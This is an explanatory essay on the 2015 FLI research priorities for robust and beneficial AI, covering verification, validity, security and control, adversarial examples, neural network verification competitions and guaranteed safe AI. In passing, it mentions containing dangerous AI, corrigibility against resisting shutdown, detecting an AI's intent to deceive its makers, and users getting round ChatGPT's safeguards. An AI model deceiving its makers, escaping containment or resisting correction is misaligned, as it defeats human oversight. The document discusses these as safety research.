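# Robustness in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 Research Priorities for Beneficial AI

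## The 2015 document and what it meant by "robust"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), drafted by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. It lists open problems in making artificial intelligence dependable and good for society, grouped under headings with pointers to existing work on each. It contains no experiments or new theorems. The drafters used "robust" much more broadly than most machine-learning researchers do now.

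### The conference and the open letter

Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Institute, and Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford. Their text grew out of the Institute's first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 with support from the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so the public record consists only of a programme, a list of participants and the slides that speakers chose to post.

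The programme, given in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had four long sessions, on the economic impact of AI, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, the "intelligence explosion" (the idea that a machine able to improve itself might do so ever faster), and law and ethics. None was about verification or computer security. The closest match to the document's eventual definition of "robust" is a question in the description of the law session: "How can we ensure that autonomous systems do what we want?" In the week of the letter, a blog post from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, described the priorities as a result of the conference. Russell and his co-authors later made the weaker claim that they had drafted the text "with input from the attendees". The division of robustness into four parts was probably the drafters' own,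 since it does not appear in the programme.

The drafters credited János Krámar, a researcher at the Institute, and Richard Mallah of the company Cambridge Semantics with major input. They also received feedback from others, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Tom Dietterich (then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with machines far more intelligent than people.

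Participants had circulated an open letter at the conference, according to a note by one of them on the site of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an Oxford research group. The Future of Life Institute announced the letter on 11 January in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories the same day. The four-paragraph letter recommends more research on making increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial" and refers the reader to an attached research priorities document for examples. By the end of January, Elon Musk, one of the signatories, had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for such research, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), and a grant competition followed.

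### Four versions of the text

Several texts have the same or nearly the same title, and the Future of Life Institute's web pages often show the date of a later posting. The page with the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the first signatures. The fuller of the Institute's two pages on the conference is dated 12 October.

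The earliest surviving version is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", and Dewey's listing of the paper (2015) at the Oxford Martin School gives the same date. An earlier draft must have existed, because the letter of 11 January already referred to an attachment. The 23 January text is the priorities document itself and is twelve pages long, about a third of them references.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is a companion to the priorities document. It repeats most of that document and is about three times as long, adding lists of further questions and chapters on forecasting and policy. It is undated, but its introduction addresses "potential grantees", which ties it to the grant competition. Much of the added material concerns very advanced AI, including how to keep such a system inside a sealed computer and how to notice that it intends to deceive its makers.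 Its compilers thanked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for its technical agenda, which clearly influenced the survey.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015), published in the Winter 2015 issue of the AAAI's *AI Magazine*, is the most widely cited version. The authors trimmed some technical suggestions and sharpened the passage on autonomous weapons, where they now asked how responsibility could "remain associated with specific human actors". They also wrote a new conclusion. Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", and the authors answered that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They kept the definitions of the four kinds of robustness word for word. By press time nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter, which the magazine reprinted in the same issue.

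In February 2016, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark posted the article on the preprint server arXiv. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is the 2015 article with the signature count raised to over 8,000, so a 2016 date in a bibliography does not indicate a later stage of their thinking.

### What the document covers

Russell and his co-authors split their questions into near-term and long-term priorities. The near-term ones fall into three groups. The first is economics: when machines will take over which jobs, what policies would help the people who lose them, and whether GDP per head still measures welfare in a heavily automated economy. The second is law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. Russell and his co-authors wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers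 might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

The third group is "Computer Science Research for Robust AI", and here the drafters listed four ways in which an AI system may fail to perform as desired, each with its own field of research:

- *Verification* is the question "how to prove that a system satisfies certain desired formal properties", or, informally, "Did I build the system right?"
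- *Validity* is the question how to keep a system "that meets its formal requirements" from having "unwanted behaviors and consequences", or "Did I build the right system?"
- *Security* is the question "how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", the only one of the four to which the drafters attached no informal version.
- *Control* is the question how to enable "meaningful human control" over a system once it is running, or "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

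A hospital machine that dispenses medicine illustrates all four. Its makers may prove that it never gives more than the maximum dose in its table (verification). The table may still be wrong for a patient who takes the same drug at home (validity). An intruder may change the table (security). If a nurse notices a problem, she must be able to stop the machine and correct it (control).

The long-term priorities apply the same four headings to AI that learns as broadly as people do and surpasses them "in most cognitive tasks". The document gives no date for such systems. It argues that a more than negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

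At this scale, verification has to cover systems that rewrite themselves. Validity comes to include teaching a machine human values that nobody can write down in full. Security also includes "containers" for AI systems whose own behaviour might be dangerous. Control becomes the search for "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction, repurposing or shutdown.

### The wide sense of "robust"

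The 2015 document calls for AI that serves society well and is "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." This wide sense of the word covers programming errors, badly chosen goals, break-ins and missing off switches alike, because each can deprive people of the benefit. An old worry also motivated the document, which quotes Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 warning that "society will reject autonomous agents" without some credible means of making them safe. Both men signed the accompanying open letter.

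The word "guaranteed" is somewhat stronger than the rest of the document supports. In defining verification, the most rigorous of its four fields, *Research Priorities* asks for methods that yield "high confidence", and it concedes that nobody can prove a system beneficial because "beneficial" has no formal definition. The open letter keeps the phrase about doing what we want but omits the guarantee, so its thousands of signatories endorsed a weaker sentence than the one in the attached document.

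The definition also doesn't distinguish between serving a system's owner and benefiting everybody else. A system may do exactly what its owner wants and harm other people. The longer survey addresses part of this problem by asking which values an AI should preserve when people disagree about them, and "who should get to decide that and when". The technical part of the priorities document has no such question.

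### Trained models and the narrow sense

The later, narrower sense of "robustness" belongs to machine learning, and it makes sense only against the way in which people build such systems.

Ordinary software engineering starts with a *specification*, a written requirement that engineers build the system to meet or check it against. For a program that sorts a list of names, it might be that the output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. This requirement is short and complete, and can be used in a proof. Nobody has a comparable specification for "this photograph shows a panda". Engineers instead collect *training data*, in this case many photographs that people have labelled, and fit a *neural network* to them. A neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through layers of simple calculations, which depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called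 parameters. Training gradually changes these numbers until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. Deep learning is the same method with many layers. The requirement then exists mainly as labelled examples, and no person has written the rule that the network follows.

Two weaknesses come with this. The first is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A network that learned road signs from daytime photographs may misread them at night. The second is the *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration. If *x* is a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly, an adversarial example is a second picture *x̃* that the network labels incorrectly,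 although the distance ‖*x* − *x̃*‖ is so small that a person can't tell the two pictures apart.

Robustness in the narrow sense means that a trained model keeps performing when its inputs change but its task stays the same. A car that reads road signs equally well in snow, in darkness and after a vandal has put stickers on them has robust vision in this sense. If its makers told it only to minimise travel time and it drives at a frightening speed, its vision is still robust, but the car is not robust in the 2015 document's sense. The wide sense therefore includes the narrow one and much more. The narrow problem also doesn't fit neatly under any one of the four headings, because a deliberately altered input is a matter of security, while an input that the designers failed to foresee is a matter of validity.

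### Deep learning in January 2015

When the document was drafted, deep learning had already won its first major contest, the annual ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labeled photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 research teams competed each year to classify a subset of it into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2010 as 28.2% and describes that year's winner as "pre-deep-learning". The winning error was still about 26% in 2011.

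In 2012, a neural network with 60 million parameters reached an error rate of 16.4% in the ImageNet competition, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. The network was the only deep learning entry that year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The competition's organisers called this a "turning point" in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the vast majority of the 2013 entries were deep networks. By 2014 the best error rate was 6.66%, compared with about 5.1% for a person, according to *Deep Image* (2015).

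These scores came from test images drawn from the same dataset as the training images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes a split of 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. A low error was evidence of accuracy on similar images, but not of robustness to other kinds of images or to images that somebody had tampered with.

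*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues in December 2013, had already shown that barely visible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. The researchers started with images that the network classified correctly and searched for tiny changes that would maximise its error. The same altered image often fooled a second network trained on different pictures, so the flaw was not a quirk of one model. A year later, only weeks before the conference, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They pointed out that much simpler linear classifiers have the same flaw, and that no one had yet built a model that resisted such changes and kept its accuracy on ordinary images.

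The priorities document is "pre-deep-learning" only in its vocabulary and examples. It lists speech recognition and image classification among AI's "remarkable successes" but never uses the term "deep learning", the method behind the latest of them. "Neural network" occurs once, in a remark on verification that cites work from 2006 and 2010, and none of the 95 references is to a deep learning paper. The document's examples are an operating-system kernel mathematically proved correct, a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell's textbook, and agents made of separate modules.

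The priorities document leaves out adversarial examples, and ignorance cannot explain the omission. Ilya Sutskever, one of Szegedy's co-authors, was in San Juan and signed the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, also signed it. The longer survey cites Szegedy's paper in an item on "deep learning discontinuity/instability".

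A likelier reason is the tradition the drafters came from. They thought of an AI system as an agent with distinct parts, such as a model of the world, a statement of goals and a procedure for choosing actions, and they hoped engineers could guarantee each part and combine those guarantees into one for the whole system. A trained network is harder to divide into such parts. Szegedy and colleagues reported in the same 2013 paper that single units in a network's upper layers seemed to carry no more meaning than random combinations of units.

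The 2015 document comes close to the newer problem once. Its discussion of long-term validity raises the question of how "learned representations of high-level human concepts" would generalise, or fail to, in radically new contexts, and says that little work existed on the subject. It treats this as a problem for the distant future, although image classifiers were already failing on pictures that looked entirely familiar.

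## Verification: proving that a system meets its requirements

Verification is the first of the four fields, and its most rigorous methods use mathematical proof. A proof covers every input of a stated kind, while a test shows only how a program behaves on the inputs tried.

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* gives the form of a verification theorem for an AI agent: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For a lift, φ could be the assumption that the door sensor works, and ψ the requirement that the lift never moves with its doors open. A proof would then show that no sequence of button presses can make the lift move with its doors open. It would not cover a lift with a broken sensor, or show that the lift stops at the right floor. Verification shows only that φ implies ψ. Whether φ is true and whether ψ is what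 people wanted are questions of validity.

### The case for proof in 2015

*Research Priorities* gives two encouraging examples from ordinary software. One is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do with a computer's hardware. Its developers proved mathematically that it meets a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The other is HACMS, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to build high-assurance software from scratch with formal methods.

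If a kernel can be verified, engineers can run an AI system on top of it and remove a class of failures in the software beneath the AI. But a verified kernel will still run a badly designed agent. *Research Priorities* therefore proposes verifying the agent's design too, and describes this as most feasible for a "componentized architecture", in which guarantees about separate modules can be combined into guarantees about the whole agent.

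A much simplified self-driving car shows how the combination works. Suppose engineers have proved three things:

- The estimated distance to an obstacle is never wrong by more than 1 metre, provided that the sensors work.
- The planner orders full braking as soon as the estimate falls to 31 metres.
- At the permitted speed on a dry road, the brakes stop the car within 30 metres.

When the estimate reaches 31 metres, the obstacle is at least 30 metres away, so the car stops in time. This can be proved without analysing the whole car at once. The combined theorem relies on the assumptions of its parts (working sensors, permitted speed, dry road). It also assumes that the obstacle stands still and doesn't appear at the last moment. The theory for more complicated agents was missing. Research Priorities called for a formal "algebra" for defining and ranking designs, and acknowledged that nobody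 had one.

The environment is the harder problem, because engineers know exactly how the machine running a conventional program behaves, but a robot's designers know only part of the world it works in. One way around this, for which the priorities document cites Louise Dennis and colleagues, is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For example, engineers might prove that a self-driving car always brakes when its software has registered a pedestrian ahead. This proof doesn't require a model of streets and pedestrians, but it guarantees less, since it would also hold for a car that never registers pedestrians.

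### Systems that rewrite themselves

The document's long-term section adds a difficulty from logic. Suppose an AI system may replace its own program only after proving that the new program is safe, and both programs act on proofs in the same formal system, *T*. To trust the new program, the old one must prove in *T* that everything provable in *T* is true. This would imply that *T* is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If the old program could complete the proof, *T* would therefore be inconsistent and its proofs worthless.

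The old program could give this assurance about a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation would have a weaker system than the one before. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* says it is unclear whether this problem can be overcome. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes it as a research topic under the name "Vingean reflection", the study of how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

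### Why learning makes proof harder

Designers who don't know the environment in advance usually let the system learn about it, which makes proof harder even if the system never rewrites itself. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees called "probably approximately correct" bounds. The priorities document says that these mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and even there need "prohibitively large sample sizes". It gives no figures, but the simplest such bound is short enough to work through.

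Suppose that training picks one rule out of a finite set *H* of possible rules. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a share ε of new cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and gets *m* independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them passes all *m* examples is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Engineers want this probability to be no larger than some small number δ. Solving for *m* gives

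*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A small neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|*H*| is 32 million times 0.693, or about 22.2 million. For an error of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) with 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001), ln(1/δ) adds only 6.9. Dividing the sum by 0.01 gives about 2.2 billion examples, practically all of them due to the size of the network. For the network with 60 million parameters that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the same formula gives about 133 billion examples, whereas ImageNet supplied 1.3 million training images.

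The bound also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use, so it does not hold under distribution shift. It further assumes that training found a rule that gets every example right. Even then, it guarantees only average accuracy. A car's vision system could be 99% accurate and make all its mistakes on pedestrians at night.

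A network trained on fewer examples can still work. The bound allows for the worst rule in *H* that fits the data, and training usually finds a much better one, as the ImageNet results showed. But engineers then have only test results, and no theorem, to show that the network works.

### Engineering discipline instead of proof

The compilers of *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* considered that formal verification might not be the best route at all. Large AI systems might gain more from good software engineering standards. Or proof might be the better method in the long run but still be too expensive for the teams closest to building a superintelligence when the moment came. In that case, they thought, it would help to know which programming errors are most dangerous, and they listed four kinds:

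- errors that lie dormant in ordinary tests and appear at larger scale or after a long time, such as a counter that overflows or rounding errors that pile up
- errors that arise when the same program runs with different libraries or on different hardware
- "Heisenbugs", which occur in normal use and vanish when a programmer looks for them with debugging tools
- errors that are hard to reproduce, for instance because they depend on the order in which parallel processes happen to run

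Their suggested remedies are equally practical. Programming languages could make programs stop with an error message when a number overflows, and someone could check the quality of the few machine-learning libraries that almost everyone relies on.

Soares and Fallenstein called program verification techniques "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left the subject out of their agenda, mainly because "a vibrant community" was already working on it. They wanted problems that few people studied, and also preferred problems that nobody could safely hand over to machines.

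### Proofs about finished networks

Researchers can avoid the sample-size problem by analysing the trained network instead of the training process. The trained network no longer changes, so they can try to prove things about it. The priorities document cites an early attempt from 2010 by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. They replaced the smooth curves inside a network with straight-line approximations, gave the result to a general-purpose logic solver, and refined the approximation whenever the solver reported a violation that did not occur in the real network. The method handled networks with at most 20 hidden nodes (the calculating units between input and output).

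Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 nodes in *Reluplex*. Each node is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU is therefore always in one of two states, and in each state its output is a linear function of its input. Fixing the state of every node would turn the network into a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes have 2^300 combinations of states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, and Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

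Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It represents each node with two variables, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out, and temporarily allows them not to match. The algorithm searches for an input that would violate the property, repairing mismatches along the way. It splits the problem in two, with one part for each state of a node, only after repairing that node five times. After splits on about a tenth of the nodes, the rest often had only one possible state left. The search can produce a counterexample by finding a violating input, or prove the property by showing that none exists.

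The test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers were exploring whether 45 small neural networks, together under 3 megabytes, could replace the table. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the intruding aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: no action needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out dangerous inputs between the simulated ones.

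They checked ten properties, with mixed results. One property required that the networks never report "no action needed" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, and it held for all 42 networks it applied to. A property about distant, slower intruders held for 41 of 45 networks, and the other four ran out of time. Checking this property took about 110 hours of computing. Another property was false for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement. In one case the search found a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining.

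Katz and colleagues also proved *local robustness*, which means that the network's advice stays the same for every input within a distance δ of a given point (a different δ from the one in the sample-size bound). The proof for one point with δ = 0.1 took four hours. They could prove robustness at all points at once only for small networks. Because the program calculated with rounded numbers, they did not claim that its results were strictly sound.

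### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Most of the leading tools now compute bounds on a network's output. Suppose we want to prove that the output of a tiny network, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), never exceeds 1.5 for any *x* between −1 and 1. Each ReLU is at most 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. If the tool splits the problem into positive and negative *x*, one ReLU is zero in each half, so the bound falls to 1 and the proof is complete. The winning tools combine tighter bounds with splitting and run thousands of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

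*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, but a tool now has about two minutes for each property, whereas the original runs took up to several days. The table shows the range of benchmarks.

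| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | What a tool must prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties about collision advice |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the right label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Aircraft part lifetime | 60,000 to 262,000 | Among others, the estimate stays within limits when some sensor readings shift by 5 to 40% |
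| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94%) in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, though the participants themselves had voted for the benchmarks.

Verified networks grew from 20 hidden nodes to 138 million parameters in sixteen years, but the properties proved about them have not broadened in the same way. For image classifiers, these properties nearly always concern tiny changes to one particular picture. The sentence benchmark, proposed with uses such as medical chatbots in mind, is also limited because a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

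Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for small pictures trained specifically for provable robustness. It labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, but only 66% provably keep the correct label under all changes of up to 2/255. For a similar classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

Verification tools contain errors too. In a 2026 competition, a tool called Agate gave 955 wrong or incomplete answers, partly because of a last-minute bug. Two others gave 94 and 58, and the winner gave one. Some benchmarks now contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report proofs of false properties.

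Rounding causes a subtler problem. Verification tools usually reason about exact numbers, but real networks calculate with rounded ones, and the same network can give slightly different results in different software. The earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026 and fixed the exact software version for checking counterexamples, but borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere. This is the second kind of dangerous error in the longer survey, and here it affects the verification tools themselves.

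### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) revived the 2015 idea in a more ambitious form. Russell and Tegmark helped write it, as did Yoshua Bengio, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team and Christian Szegedy, whose 2013 paper had revealed adversarial examples. The paper argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

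Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the 2015 paper's terms, the world model corresponds to φ and the safety specification to ψ. With a world model, a proof can cover effects on people, not just the network's numerical outputs as in the competition's benchmarks.

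Critics have concentrated on φ, the assumptions about the environment. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that software could rarely obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that accurate models must be possible because an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need one. They added that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit.

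The first answer is correct but hard to apply over long periods. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe in that model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. A system that runs for years therefore needs either an extremely accurate model or one that people keep correcting.

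The third answer is the strongest, since testers also assume that the future will resemble their tests. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, replies that the scheme's supporters must still convince people that the world model matches reality, and that they could spend that effort on asking directly what might go wrong. Making assumptions explicit is useful when there are few enough to check one by one, which may be true for an aircraft controller but isn't for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

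Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, defended the programme in the discussion under Dickson's post. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies and, more convincingly, that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that proof is possible. Other commenters doubted that anyone could derive even the freezing of water under pressure from fundamental physics without looking at experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

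Another commenter in the same discussion distinguished between proving that a program behaves as its programmers intended and proving that it harms nothing else. Programmers can produce the first kind of proof, which protects the program against many attacks. The second would have to cover every unknown bug, in any database on the internet, that a sequence of innocent-looking requests might trigger.

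DNA synthesis machines show the same gap. The maintainer of Hypothesis attacked a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, as he understood it, that such machines should prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thought would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the same proposal for a much narrower goal, a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Engineers can specify how to compare an order with a known list, but they can't specify harmlessness.

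The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond any useful verification. Supporters of verification mostly don't dispute this, and look for ways around it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that examines a trained network, works out which algorithm it has learned and rewrites that algorithm as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. He calls this a toy example. The proof was possible because addition, unlike most tasks people give to neural networks, has an exact definition.

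A more general approach is to verify the network's output instead of the network itself. An AI system might write a program or design a circuit and attach a proof that the result meets its specification. People would accept the work only if the proof passed a check, and they would not need to understand or trust the AI.

### What AI-written proofs change

This plan depends on AI that is good at writing proofs. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues noted that guaranteeing even simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised labour. They expected AI to take over much of it. In the approach they outlined, one model translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one, another searches for proofs, and both are trained on each success. Omohundro commented on Dickson's post that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026.

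They were right, and if anything too cautious. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems, including some that mathematicians had sought for decades. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The length of such a proof hardly matters for trust, because the program that checks it can be short. Dalrymple and colleagues say a simple checker takes a few hundred lines of code, which people can write and inspect.

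This changes a great deal for the parts of the 2015 programme that resemble seL4. The main concern in the longer survey was that proof would take too much effort when it mattered, and finding proofs now takes far less. Kernels, cryptographic software and translations of old programs into safer languages are obvious candidates, since engineers can state fairly exactly what such software must do. Even for these, someone has to write the specification, and if an AI system writes it, a person still needs to read it. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written, so it can't detect that the specification was wrong.

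The gain from better proof-writing is smaller for systems that act in the physical world. A machine can settle a theorem about prime numbers by reasoning alone, but a theorem about a physical system depends on assumptions φ about such things as drivers, weather or human cells, and a better proof doesn't make φ true. AI may help to build better world models, as Dalrymple and colleagues hope, but people would have to test them against observations, like any other scientific model.

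AI is already improving the tools that search for proofs about trained networks. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong answers in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, which wrote the program. But nobody has proved vibecheck itself correct, and competitors who report that a property holds don't have to submit a proof that an independent checker could examine. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, the reliability of such a result depends on the tool's code.

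## Validity: when a correct system still does the wrong thing

Validity concerns what can go wrong even after engineers have correctly proved that assumptions φ imply requirements ψ. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* describes two ways a verified agent can fail to be beneficial. The world may not satisfy φ, leading the agent to violate ψ, or the agent may satisfy ψ but behave in ways that people find highly undesirable.

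The two failures can combine, because satisfying ψ sometimes does harm only when φ is false. For example, the medicine dispenser's dose limit is harmless if patients get the drug from nowhere else, as its makers silently assumed, but it allows an overdose when a patient also takes the drug at home.

### A false assumption on an icy road

Braking shows how a false φ defeats a sound proof. A car that brakes as hard as the road allows stops after a distance of

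*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is its speed, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road with a friction of 0.7, this gives 400 / 13.7, or about 29 metres. Engineers can therefore prove that a gap of 30 metres is enough for a car that brakes at once for a stationary obstacle.

On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same car needs 400 / 1.96, or about 204 metres, to stop. After 30 metres it is still moving at 18.5 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at more than nine tenths of its original speed. The proof is correct, but it applies only to roads with a friction coefficient of at least 0.68.

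Engineers could assume only that friction is at least 0.1. The theorem would then cover ice, but the car would have to keep 204 metres clear on dry summer days too. Alternatively, the car could estimate friction as it drives and slow down accordingly. At 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), it can stop within 30 metres even on ice. This design is more useful, but its proof relies on the new assumption that the car estimates friction correctly before it reaches the ice.

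The wording of ψ partly determines which kind of failure this is. If ψ is "the car stops before the obstacle", the car on ice violates it. If ψ is "the planner orders full braking when the obstacle is 30 metres away", the car satisfies it but still crashes.

### Distribution shift is the same failure

A trained model also relies on the assumption that the inputs it receives from its environment will resemble its training data. When learning theorists prove sample-size bounds, they state this assumption precisely, but people who deploy models seldom write it down.

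Suppose a network misreads 1% of road signs by day and 30% by night, and 2% of its training and test photographs show night scenes. Its average error on these photographs is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%. For someone who does half of their driving after dark, the error is 15.5%. Only the mix of inputs has changed. The test photographs can't reveal the problem because they have the same mix as the training photographs.

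Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some hospitals that supplied the scans had higher pneumonia rates than others, and the networks learned to recognise scans from those hospitals. The networks performed much worse on unfamiliar scans (summarised in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

A car can estimate friction as a single number and compare it with 0.68. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how closely an X-ray resembles a set of earlier X-rays, though methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are attempts to provide one.

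### A missing passage on learning

Russell and his co-authors seem to have been unsure where this problem belonged. In their long-term discussion of validity, they call strong guarantees for machine learning "an area we highlighted for short-term validity research", but their near-term discussion of validity contains no such passage. After describing the two failures there, they turn to ethics and ask what good behaviour means in each field of use and which ethical rules a machine can apply quickly enough in an emergency.

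All four versions of the text have this gap:

| Version | Where the passage on learning guarantees stands | What the long-term section refers back to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 text | Under verification | Strong guarantees for machine learning |
| Longer survey | Under verification | Reliable generalisation of concepts |
| *AI Magazine* article | Nowhere | Strong guarantees for machine learning |
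| 2016 copy of the article | Nowhere | Strong guarantees for machine learning |

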